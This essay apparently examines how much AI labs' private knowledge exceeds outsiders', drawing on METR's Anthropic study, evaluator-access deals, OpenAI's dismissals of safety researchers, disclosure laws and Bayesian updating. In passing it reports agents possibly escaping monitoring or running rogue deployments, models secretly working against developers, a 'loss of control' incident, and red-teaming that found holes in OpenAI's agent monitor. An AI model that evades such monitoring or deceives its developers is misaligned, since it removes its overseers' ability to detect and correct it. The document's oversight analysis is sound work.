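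McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood relative to its safety policy. Readers could then compare the company's estimate with METR's. The analysis might not include the missing evidence, because Anthropic would have the same reasons to withhold it.

### What METR could learn from public data

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presented METR's tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. As the title indicates, METR reached the same general conclusion about the direction of progress without using unreleased models, though the full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Tests of public models can reveal rapid improvement, but METR needed Anthropic's records to show whether more computing power, more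 researchers or AI itself caused it.

Four days later METR discussed some internal data that OpenAI had made public. The data gave the loss of 13 base models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's own systems that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI had used the same kind of test to forecast GPT-4's performance. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the results and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

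The measure is log-perplexity, the logarithm of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, that uncertainty was falling by about 2% a year before the rate rose to about 14%. The 7.1 figure, which comes from a narrow test on one company's code, can't be compared with METR's 1.9 for Anthropic, because a given fall in log-perplexity doesn't correspond to a fixed number of points on a benchmark index.

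The private information behind this estimate was the loss, which OpenAI's staff could measure for each model as they trained it. They could watch the change develop during 2026, while outsiders got the whole series at once near the end of the year. Anyone could then refit the lines and dispute the result, which nobody can do with most of METR's evidence from Anthropic. Unlike METR's estimate for Anthropic, this one also did not depend on an unreleased model. The graph includes one, but METR left it out of the fit.

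### Who changed their minds

The clearest change was at METR, whose staff wrote that a marked acceleration at Anthropic would ordinarily be surprising. AI progress depends heavily on growing computing power, and new ideas tend to become harder to find, so doubling the pace would require an enormous increase in some other input. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the team believed that the pace had doubled. They were already well informed and had followed the company for years, but the private data still changed their view on this question substantially.

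In its published review, METR called it plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, went slightly further. From her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, she wrote that the company had apparently already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Mowshowitz was surprised that METR was surprised. He changed his own views only slightly, towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks, because he had already changed them a lot based on public information. He thought people who now had to change their minds substantially had been making a mistake before. This is a fair challenge to anyone who ignored Anthropic's statements, but it doesn't show that the public evidence had been sufficient, because Mowshowitz could have been right for reasons that would not have persuaded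 a more cautious reader.

He gives the example of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a smaller speed-up during the year, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. That is well below METR's central estimate of 2, but the upper end matches the lowest figure METR said would not surprise it. Someone who gave little weight to the redacted evidence could still defend a number near Greenblatt's.

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He had already seen the evidence, so his agreement is some reassurance that METR understood it correctly. But his agreement is not independent confirmation, because both relied on the same company's data.

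The commentator Ramez Naam remained sceptical of how much such measurements mean. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks favour neat tasks with answers a machine can check, and that AI does much worse on ordinary work inside the companies. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. It also fell well behind AI 2027, a widely discussed scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. Mowshowitz compared METR's findings with the same scenario and thought Anthropic was several months ahead of it.

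Their disagreement is partly about which evidence counts. An index of well-specified tasks can rise quickly while models still struggle with long, poorly defined projects, so METR's result and OpenAI's data could both be accurate. METR was unsure how far the acceleration extended to less clearly defined work. Records of how Anthropic's staff use AI on real projects would help settle this, but Naam writes that he used hardly any Anthropic data because the company had not released any as detailed as OpenAI's.

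## Letting evaluators in: whether access and disclosure rules shorten the lead

On 15 October 2026, two weeks before METR finished its study of the speed of progress at Anthropic, the company announced that it had given six METR researchers nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI named four outside assessors of its own a month later. California already required labs to report on the internal use of their models. These arrangements let some people outside the labs see more, but most outside researchers have no such access. They will learn more only if the evaluators and officials can pass on what they find.

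### Employee-level access at Anthropic

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR researchers have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. These conversations could matter as much as the documents, because an employee may mention a problem that METR would not have known to ask about. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits.

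METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories. If METR considers a removal unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed information, so readers would know that something was missing.

SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside reviewers and needs the company's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, having published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Reviewers in the middle tier have publication rights similar to METR's but less access. Anthropic was also discussing access with Hugging Face.

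Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that big banks get whole teams of inspectors, while six people at a frontier lab will struggle to keep up with the reading. Krell has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point, since its transcripts alone would have taken one person decades to read.

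METR's November report doesn't show how well the new terms work, because METR had started that study in August and Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from it. UA.News reports that the narrower categories include the three kinds of information that METR already can't see. None of these obviously covers estimates of how fast progress is accelerating, so if a later report still left out such estimates, that would suggest the categories are wider than they sound.

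### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

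The companies worried that evaluators who worked inside a lab could take its trade secrets to a rival. One proposal would have had employees watch the evaluators work, and another would have stopped evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both would make assessments worse, since staff are less likely to speak frankly in front of a colleague, and an evaluator who has seen two labs can notice that one lacks a safeguard the other considers essential.

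The worry was reasonable, because researchers already spread secrets through gossip and job changes. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that earlier that year, attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

The harder problem is that some facts are both trade secrets and evidence of danger. For example, the way a lab rewards a model's written reasoning is part of its training recipe, but an evaluator needs to know it to judge whether that reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. A rule that protects all trade secrets would hide some of the evidence about risk.

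The evaluators replied with a public letter setting out minimum conditions, including independent control of their findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. On 14 October METR also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access.

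By then Anthropic's position had apparently softened. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October, and a week later Anthropic announced METR's terms. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

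These terms are much better for evaluators than the ones the sources described on 5 October. Labs still have informal influence, because a lab that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back. METR and Redwood Research stood by the findings in their report on the Hugging Face incident. But they said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted it, and readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

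### Accenture's appointment

In September Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

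Evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses. Payment for the assessment alone would be less of a problem, since companies also pay their financial auditors. But if Faculty published a damaging report, Accenture could lose the much larger benefits of its partnership with Anthropic.

METR has a stronger claim to independence. It relies mainly on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs. But it still depends partly on the labs, because the companies it assesses give it large amounts of free model access, and much of its research would be harder without that access.

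Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. In mid-October, Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, so there was not yet any published work to judge Faculty by.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR had been his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents'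 reasoning.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang did not link her dismissal to a particular evaluator, but warned that colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

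OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also claimed that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

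Outsiders can't judge the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received any. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule about documents while doing legitimate work with an evaluator, especially if the rule is unclear. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

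The dismissals may make employees more cautious whichever account is right. An evaluator with access to a lab's files still depends on employees who know which files matter. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the managers responsible. It does not list nonprofit evaluators among those recipients, so an employee who talks to METR depends much more on the company's own rules for protection.

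The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but it did not. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. In November, OpenAI chose METR as one of its assessors.

### OpenAI's four assessors

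On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a company post saying that, depending on their needs, assessors would get internal resources such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies had signed in September.

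| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader test of monitoring still needs agreement |
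| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms for interviews are stricter, and Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The public might therefore learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm a warning without learning what the warning was.

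OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators with employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the new agreements but argued that they fell well short of that promise. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Balesni recalled that during his last week at OpenAI, he saw outside evaluators bargaining with the company for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

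Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) went further, objecting that OpenAI could decide much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism. The company acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three investigations at each developer. The first would analyse internal incidents and whether training may hide signs of worse misalignment. The second would assess whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and the third would measure how much AI speeds up the developer's research. At OpenAI, METR has so far agreed to examine misalignment in a single training run, so even a flawless examination could miss a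 dangerous habit that developed in a different run.

### What the law requires

Labs cannot withdraw from legal duties as they can from voluntary agreements. The table lists the main rules through which outsiders could learn something about internal models.

| Law | What a lab must report | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the lab sets |
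| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The same office | Usually within 15 days of discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | That a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations of training compute | The European Commission | Within two weeks |
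| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | The Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay |

Labs can't report an incident until they notice it, which sometimes took weeks or months in 2026, so even short reporting deadlines don't ensure prompt disclosure. California also defines a critical safety incident narrowly, mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so an intrusion that injures nobody may not qualify. The definition can, however, include a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

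Quarterly summaries add a delay of their own. If a lab reports every *T* months and an important finding is equally likely to come at any point in between, then

*average wait* = *T* / 2

With *T* = 3, officials wait a month and a half on average, about as long as Anthropic's six-week lead in knowledge about Claude Mythos Preview. California's officials could therefore expect to hear about a model like that at roughly the same time as everyone else. The summaries are more useful for a model that a lab never announces.

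European rules depend heavily on when a model goes on the market. Labs that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice send the AI Office a detailed report on a new model by that date. The AI Act generally exempts research and development before then, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out arguments for and against applying the Act to models that a lab uses only in its own work. The duty to report large training runs could give the Commission an early warning, but it is also unclear whether that duty covers models that a lab never intends to sell.

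Two papers from 2026 examine what such laws miss. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three problems: this unclear scope, many rules' reliance on an assessment at one moment while a lab keeps changing its internal systems, and officials' dependence on the lab to tell them that a system exists.

Charnock and colleagues concentrate on the content of the reports. Because SB 53 leaves this open, a lab could comply with a few reassuring paragraphs. Regular figures for the indicators that the researchers propose, such as the extent of human review, would be harder to dress up than a general statement. If the share of code that humans reviewed fell from 80% to 20% in a year, officials would see that the lab was relying more on its models even if every summary called the risk low. (Those percentages are only an illustration.)

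Labs may resist binding rules of this kind. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complained that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on internal deployment. He also objected to Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law.

### From a few outsiders to everyone

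When a few evaluators gain access, a lab's lead over them can almost disappear. Its lead over everyone else stays the same until the evaluators publish, and other researchers are unlikely to hear much informally before then. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved get the most sensitive information about unreleased models, which they discuss using codenames. METR also tells its staff not to comment on labs based on nonpublic information. These rules make labs more willing to share, but they leave even most METR employees as outsiders. The findings of GPT-4's early testers also stayed private until the release.

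Access can still help the public indirectly. An evaluator may find a weakness that the lab then fixes, which makes the models safer to use even if other researchers learn nothing new about them. METR's tests of monitoring systems, for example, could allow OpenAI and Anthropic to make such fixes.

Reports to regulators shorten the labs' lead over officials, who can ask questions and order changes where the law allows it. California exempts SB 53 reports from public records requests, so a university researcher can't obtain them. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that combines and anonymizes the details of critical safety incidents. An incident could take up to a year to appear in it, and readers might not learn which lab was responsible.

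Officials can make information public faster by going to court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the case produces documents and testimony, outsiders may learn far more about the incidents than they would have under the reporting rules.

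Only publication shortens the lead for ordinary outside researchers, and how much it helps depends on what is published. METR's November report gave everyone the scores of three models that Anthropic had not released, which outsiders would otherwise have learned later or never. But Anthropic's redactions kept other researchers from testing some of METR's conclusions about risk. The loss data that OpenAI published later that month was more useful for this kind of checking.

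Regular reports would help more than occasional ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside participating companies could have started a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to assess companies periodically rather than around the release of a particular model. If labs keep taking part, outsiders could learn about internal systems that never go on sale.

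Training methods would remain private even then. METR cannot see model architecture at Anthropic, OpenAI can redact confidential evidence from its assessors' reports, and California keeps its summaries from the public. Outside researchers still have to wait for a lab to publish its methods, a rival to discover them, or someone to leak them.

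## What a lead of a few months can justify

An outsider who can't see a lab's private evidence can still estimate how much that evidence would probably change their mind. This depends on how long the lab's lead is and how quickly estimates of the risk change as evidence comes in.

### An estimate of two and a half months

The best figure for the length of the lead is a guess. In a 2026 post written with Anders, Buck Shlegeris thought that working at a frontier lab would teach him about as much of use as a crystal ball showing "semi-public" information from 2.5 months in the future, meaning published work and the rumours that reach him. He said the lab employees he had asked gave a similar median answer, but he didn't say how many he had asked. No proper survey exists, and he would like someone to do one.

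Buck considered three areas of knowledge and put safety work first. Staff know more than outsiders about how a lab trains its models to behave, which problems come up and how the lab prevents misuse. They also know their colleagues. An outsider has trouble judging whether managers would react sensibly to evidence that a model was misaligned, even though this is not exactly a secret, and what someone learns about one company may not apply to another.

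He put the abilities of new models second, because labs now tend to release models soon after testing them. Insiders are also sometimes surprised by new models. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, was much better than most people, including employees of American labs, had expected. He ranked algorithms and architecture last. The important secrets he could think of there, such as the Chinchilla laws, are now mostly public.

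The figure is probably too low for most outsiders, because Buck is well connected. It also measures usefulness rather than the effect on an estimate of risk. A detail about how a lab trains its models could help a researcher choose a project without changing how worried they are.

Buck expected the lead to shrink at first, as competition pushed labs to release models faster, and then to grow if AI-driven research put one lab clearde ahead. Labs might also sell finished products, such as coding assistants, instead of direct access to their models, making it harder for customers to see what the models were doing. Less information might get out through gossip, too. He thought a two-month delay would do more harm in those conditions, because outsiders' research could be obsolete before they learned what the lab had done. He appears to have written this before METR found that progress at Anthropic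 had roughly doubled, so some of the growth he expected may already have begun.

### How readers responded

Several replies to Buck's post mentioned things his estimate might have missed. One commenter argued that employees learn more from running experiments than from reading about other people's results. The results of an employee's own experiments are information too, so Buck's estimate of 2.5 months may be too low.

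Another commenter wrote that people inside a lab work on an idea for years before they know it will succeed. OpenAI's reasoning models are a possible example, since Hunter Lightman was already working on mathematical reasoning there in 2022, two years before o1. Many such ideas fail, so an employee who hears about one early should change their forecast only a little. The commenter still considered hearing about ideas early a much better guide to the future than Twitter posts.

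Inside access can also make people less well informed. A commenter pointed out that employees who are sure their lab has the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it, and so miss things outsiders know, just as many established companies knew about the startups that threatened them but dismissed them as irrelevant.

The writer of one reply had the impression that labs had kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and was puzzled that open-weight models were supposedly not far behind. Perhaps distillation explained more of the catching up than Buck thought, or the open models were worse than they looked, or the secrets didn't matter much. Only the last explanation clearly supports a figure as low as 2.5 months.

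Readers also disagreed about character training, Buck's main example of important private knowledge. One asked why labs would guard it so closely when it seemed less valuable to competitors than methods that make models more capable. Another replied that labs were already fairly open about it. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and Anthropic has written about its models' characters and worked on an open implementation. If that reply is right, Buck overestimated part of the gap he considered most important. But a description of the behaviour a lab wants doesn't explain how the lab trains a model to behave that way.

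### From months to probabilities

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a particular kind of catastrophe. Suppose also that an insider already has all the evidence the outsider will have in *L* months, and that both interpret evidence the same way. Then the insider's estimate today is the one the outsider will hold in *L* months.

An outsider who puts a risk at 10% can't predict whether an insider's estimate will be higher or lower. If they expected it to be higher on average, they should already have raised their own. The insider's extra knowledge has probably moved the insider's estimate in one direction or the other, but it is no reason by itself for the outsider to become more or less worried.

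Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, worked out how far it should move. Their result concerns a Bayesian, someone who changes their beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. They define uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the person gives to an event, and movement as the sum of the squares of all the changes in *p*. From the start until the person learns the answer,

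*expected total movement* = *p*(1 − *p*)

One of their examples is a person waiting to see whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. The probability starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it falls to 0 and stays there, which gives a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50%, and the second toss takes it to either 0 or 100%. The movement is then 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

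For the outsider at 10%, the expected total movement is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the evidence arrives evenly over *T* months, a lead of *L* months contains a share *L*/*T* of it. Since a Bayesian's later changes can't be predicted from earlier ones, the expected squares simply add up, and the typical gap between insider and outsider is

*typical gap* = √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *L*/*T*)

With a lead of 2.5 months and evidence spread over 20 years, or 240 months, this comes to

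√(0.09 × 2.5/240) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 percentage points. The table also gives results for seven months, which is roughly how long OpenAI had GPT-4 before its release, and for a question that evidence will settle within five years.

| Lead | Time until the answer is known | Typical gap from 10% | Highest possible chance that the insider is at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 20 years | 3 points | 0.6% |
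| 7 months | 20 years | 5 points | 1.6% |
| 2.5 months | 5 years | 6 points | 2.3% |
| 7 months | 5 years | 10 points | 6.2% |

The last column uses a standard inequality that holds for a distribution of any shape. The chance that the insider's estimate is at least 40 points above the outsider's is at most *V* / (*V* + 0.4²), where *V* is the square of the typical gap.

The 40-point gap between estimates of 10% and 50% is thus about 13 times the typical gap in the first row and four times the typical gap in the last. A longer lead would not make a 40-point gap typical. Even someone who already knew whether the catastrophe would happen would put its probability at 0% nine times out of ten and at 100% the other time, so the typical gap from 10% would be 30 points. A Bayesian who starts at 10% also has at most a one in five chance of ever reaching 50%, because the catastrophe must happen in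 at least half of the cases where they reach 50%, and it happens in only 10% of all cases.

A particular lab could have made a rare and alarming discovery, but that should have greatly changed the views of most people who saw it, and Buck's acquaintances at the labs reported moderate changes at most. When an insider puts a probability at 50% and an outsider puts it at 10%, they probably disagree because they started from different assumptions or interpret the same evidence differently, rather than because the insider has private knowledge.

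Private information matters more for questions that events will settle soon. Someone might give even odds that AI will take over most of a lab's research within two years. The expected movement is then 0.25 over 24 months, and a lead of 2.5 months produces a typical gap of 16 percentage points between insiders and outsiders. An insider can reasonably be much more confident than outsiders about what next year's models will do while differing only slightly from outsiders about the risk over 20 years.

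### Where the calculation could go wrong

Evidence rarely arrives evenly. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will lose an election if he makes a single gaffe. Each day without one raises his chances slightly, and a gaffe reduces them to zero. Suppose evidence about AI comes in ten large pieces, scattered at random over 20 years, and each typically moves the 10% estimate by about 9.5 points. A 2.5-month lead would include one of these pieces about a tenth of the time. Most insiders would then agree with outsiders almost exactly, and the few who had seen a large piece would differ by about 9.5 points.

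The average over all these cases is still the 3 points in the table, which is the right figure for an outsider who has no idea whether a lab is withholding something large. When a lab pauses training or unexpectedly restricts a new model, outsiders should allow for a larger gap, because its staff may have seen something unusual.

Faster progress produces more evidence each month, but the typical gap grows only with the square root of the amount of evidence. If evidence came in twice as fast, a lead of 2.5 months would contain as much evidence as five months does now, and the gap would rise from about 3 points to a little over 4. Doubling the gap would require evidence to come in four times as fast.

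Some secrets never come out, so no number of months of public news can substitute for them. Their effect depends on how much they reveal about the risk. If a lab's permanent secrets contained as much evidence as its whole 2.5-month lead, the typical gap would again be a little over 4 points. For the typical gap to reach 20 points on the 20-year question, an insider would need as much private evidence as almost nine years of ordinary news provides.

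People also don't update like ideal Bayesians. Augenblick and Rabin tested their result on more than 3,000 forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' estimates moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. The same excess would increase the typical gap by only about a tenth. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Lab employees see a lot of weak evidence, such as a colleague's story about an impressive result, and could end up more alarmed or more relaxed than it warrants. Outsiders might react too little when strong evidence finally reaches them.

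The weakest assumption is that everyone interprets evidence in the same way. Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%, using its own precise definition because Anthropic's was vague. If Anthropic thought its prediction more likely than not, the two estimates were at least 44 percentage points apart. A Bayesian who starts at 6% has at most a 12% chance of ever reaching 50%, so private evidence alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Some of the gap may have come from the difference in definitions.

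People who had read the same public version of METR's study of Anthropic were similarly split. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much" to support such fears. Later that month OpenAI published richer data about its own research, which showed only a small increase in the pace of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. OpenAI's staff still found AI very valuable, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. Two people who reasoned in the same way could therefore have reached different conclusions about the whole industry if one had access to Anthropic's records and the other to OpenAI's.

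### How far published forecasts moved in a quarter

Regularly updated forecasts provide a check on these numbers. The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good at programming that a leading lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, shifts of about a year and a half in three months.

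Some of this was a response to new evidence. Recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizons, and METR had published an improved version of its measurements. The forecasters had also reanalysed older data. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks he thought an automated coder would have to complete with 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The effect of each change is easy to estimate if the horizon doubles at a constant rate, though the team's model is more complicated. In April 2026, late 2029 was about 44 months away, or eight doublings of 5.5 months. Eight doublings of four months take 32 months, so the faster pace brings the date forward by a year. Dividing the requirement by three saves another 1.6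 doublings, or about six months. Roughly a third of his revision therefore came from the lower requirement. Lifland revised his forecast by as much without reporting such a change.

To compare the revision with the formula, we have to turn dates into probabilities. Kokotajlo had given about even odds of an automated coder by the end of 2029. If the spread of his forecast resembled one that the team's model produced in August, his new median implies a chance of roughly two-thirds by that date, a rise of about 17 points. The formula gives a typical change of 13 points for three months of evidence on an even-odds question that resolves in 44 months, so his revision was a little larger than usual.

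A change in the expected date has a smaller effect on the risk. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% if the automated coder arrives before a certain date and 5% if it arrives later, and considers early and late arrival equally likely. Their overall estimate is 10%. If the chance of early arrival rises to two-thirds, the estimate rises to just under 12%.

A change in method can move a forecast more than three months of news. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the project's December 2025 update, introduced a model that predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old model did. The team attributed much of the difference to expecting AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

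In August 2026 the forecasts hardly moved, but the team added new ways of making them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a simple one based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at a lab. If uplift is *u* today, has to reach *U*, and *u* − 1 doubles every *D* months, then

*months to wait* = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's values were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = 5, which gives about 21 months. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that *D* was closer to 3.5, which would have given 15 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 partly out of respect for two colleagues' judgement. Two people with the same surveys could therefore disagree by six months. The team also decided that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as technology allows, with no government intervention to slow it. A forecaster who had previously allowed for such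 a slowdown would get an earlier date from this change alone.

Individual forecasts are also noisy. One commenter on LessWrong's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compared his views with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after more thought and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Other forecasts have reversed direction. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) moved towards longer timelines because progress that year had not been unusually fast. A later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, moved towards expecting faster progress. The earlier expectation was that AI could manage software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were easy and cheap to check, but the factor seemed to be around 20. If task length doubles every four months, that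 error equals about nine months of progress, much more than Buck's estimate of the insider's lead.

Augenblick and Rabin show why such reversals in expected dates don't prove that forecasters overreact. A probability has to stay between 0 and 100%, which limits how much it should swing as a Bayesian forecaster updates it. An expected date has no such limits, so it can reasonably swing a lot if the forecaster was very uncertain to begin with.

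The largest revision came after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They meant AI good enough that a lab would rather rely on it entirely than employ the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change. They calculated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, and even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

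Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. With the same spread as before, his chance of seeing such a system by mid-2030 would have risen from 50% to nearly 90%. The shift was about three times the typical quarterly change, and its main cause was evidence from inside a lab. This is the best example of private information justifying a markedly different forecast. Even so, someone who puts the danger at 15% if the system arrives early and 5% if it arrives late would raise their overall risk estimate only from 10% to about 14%. The estimate would rise further if they also thought that such rapid progress made early arrival more dangerous, as Lifland and his colleagues do. They wrote that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

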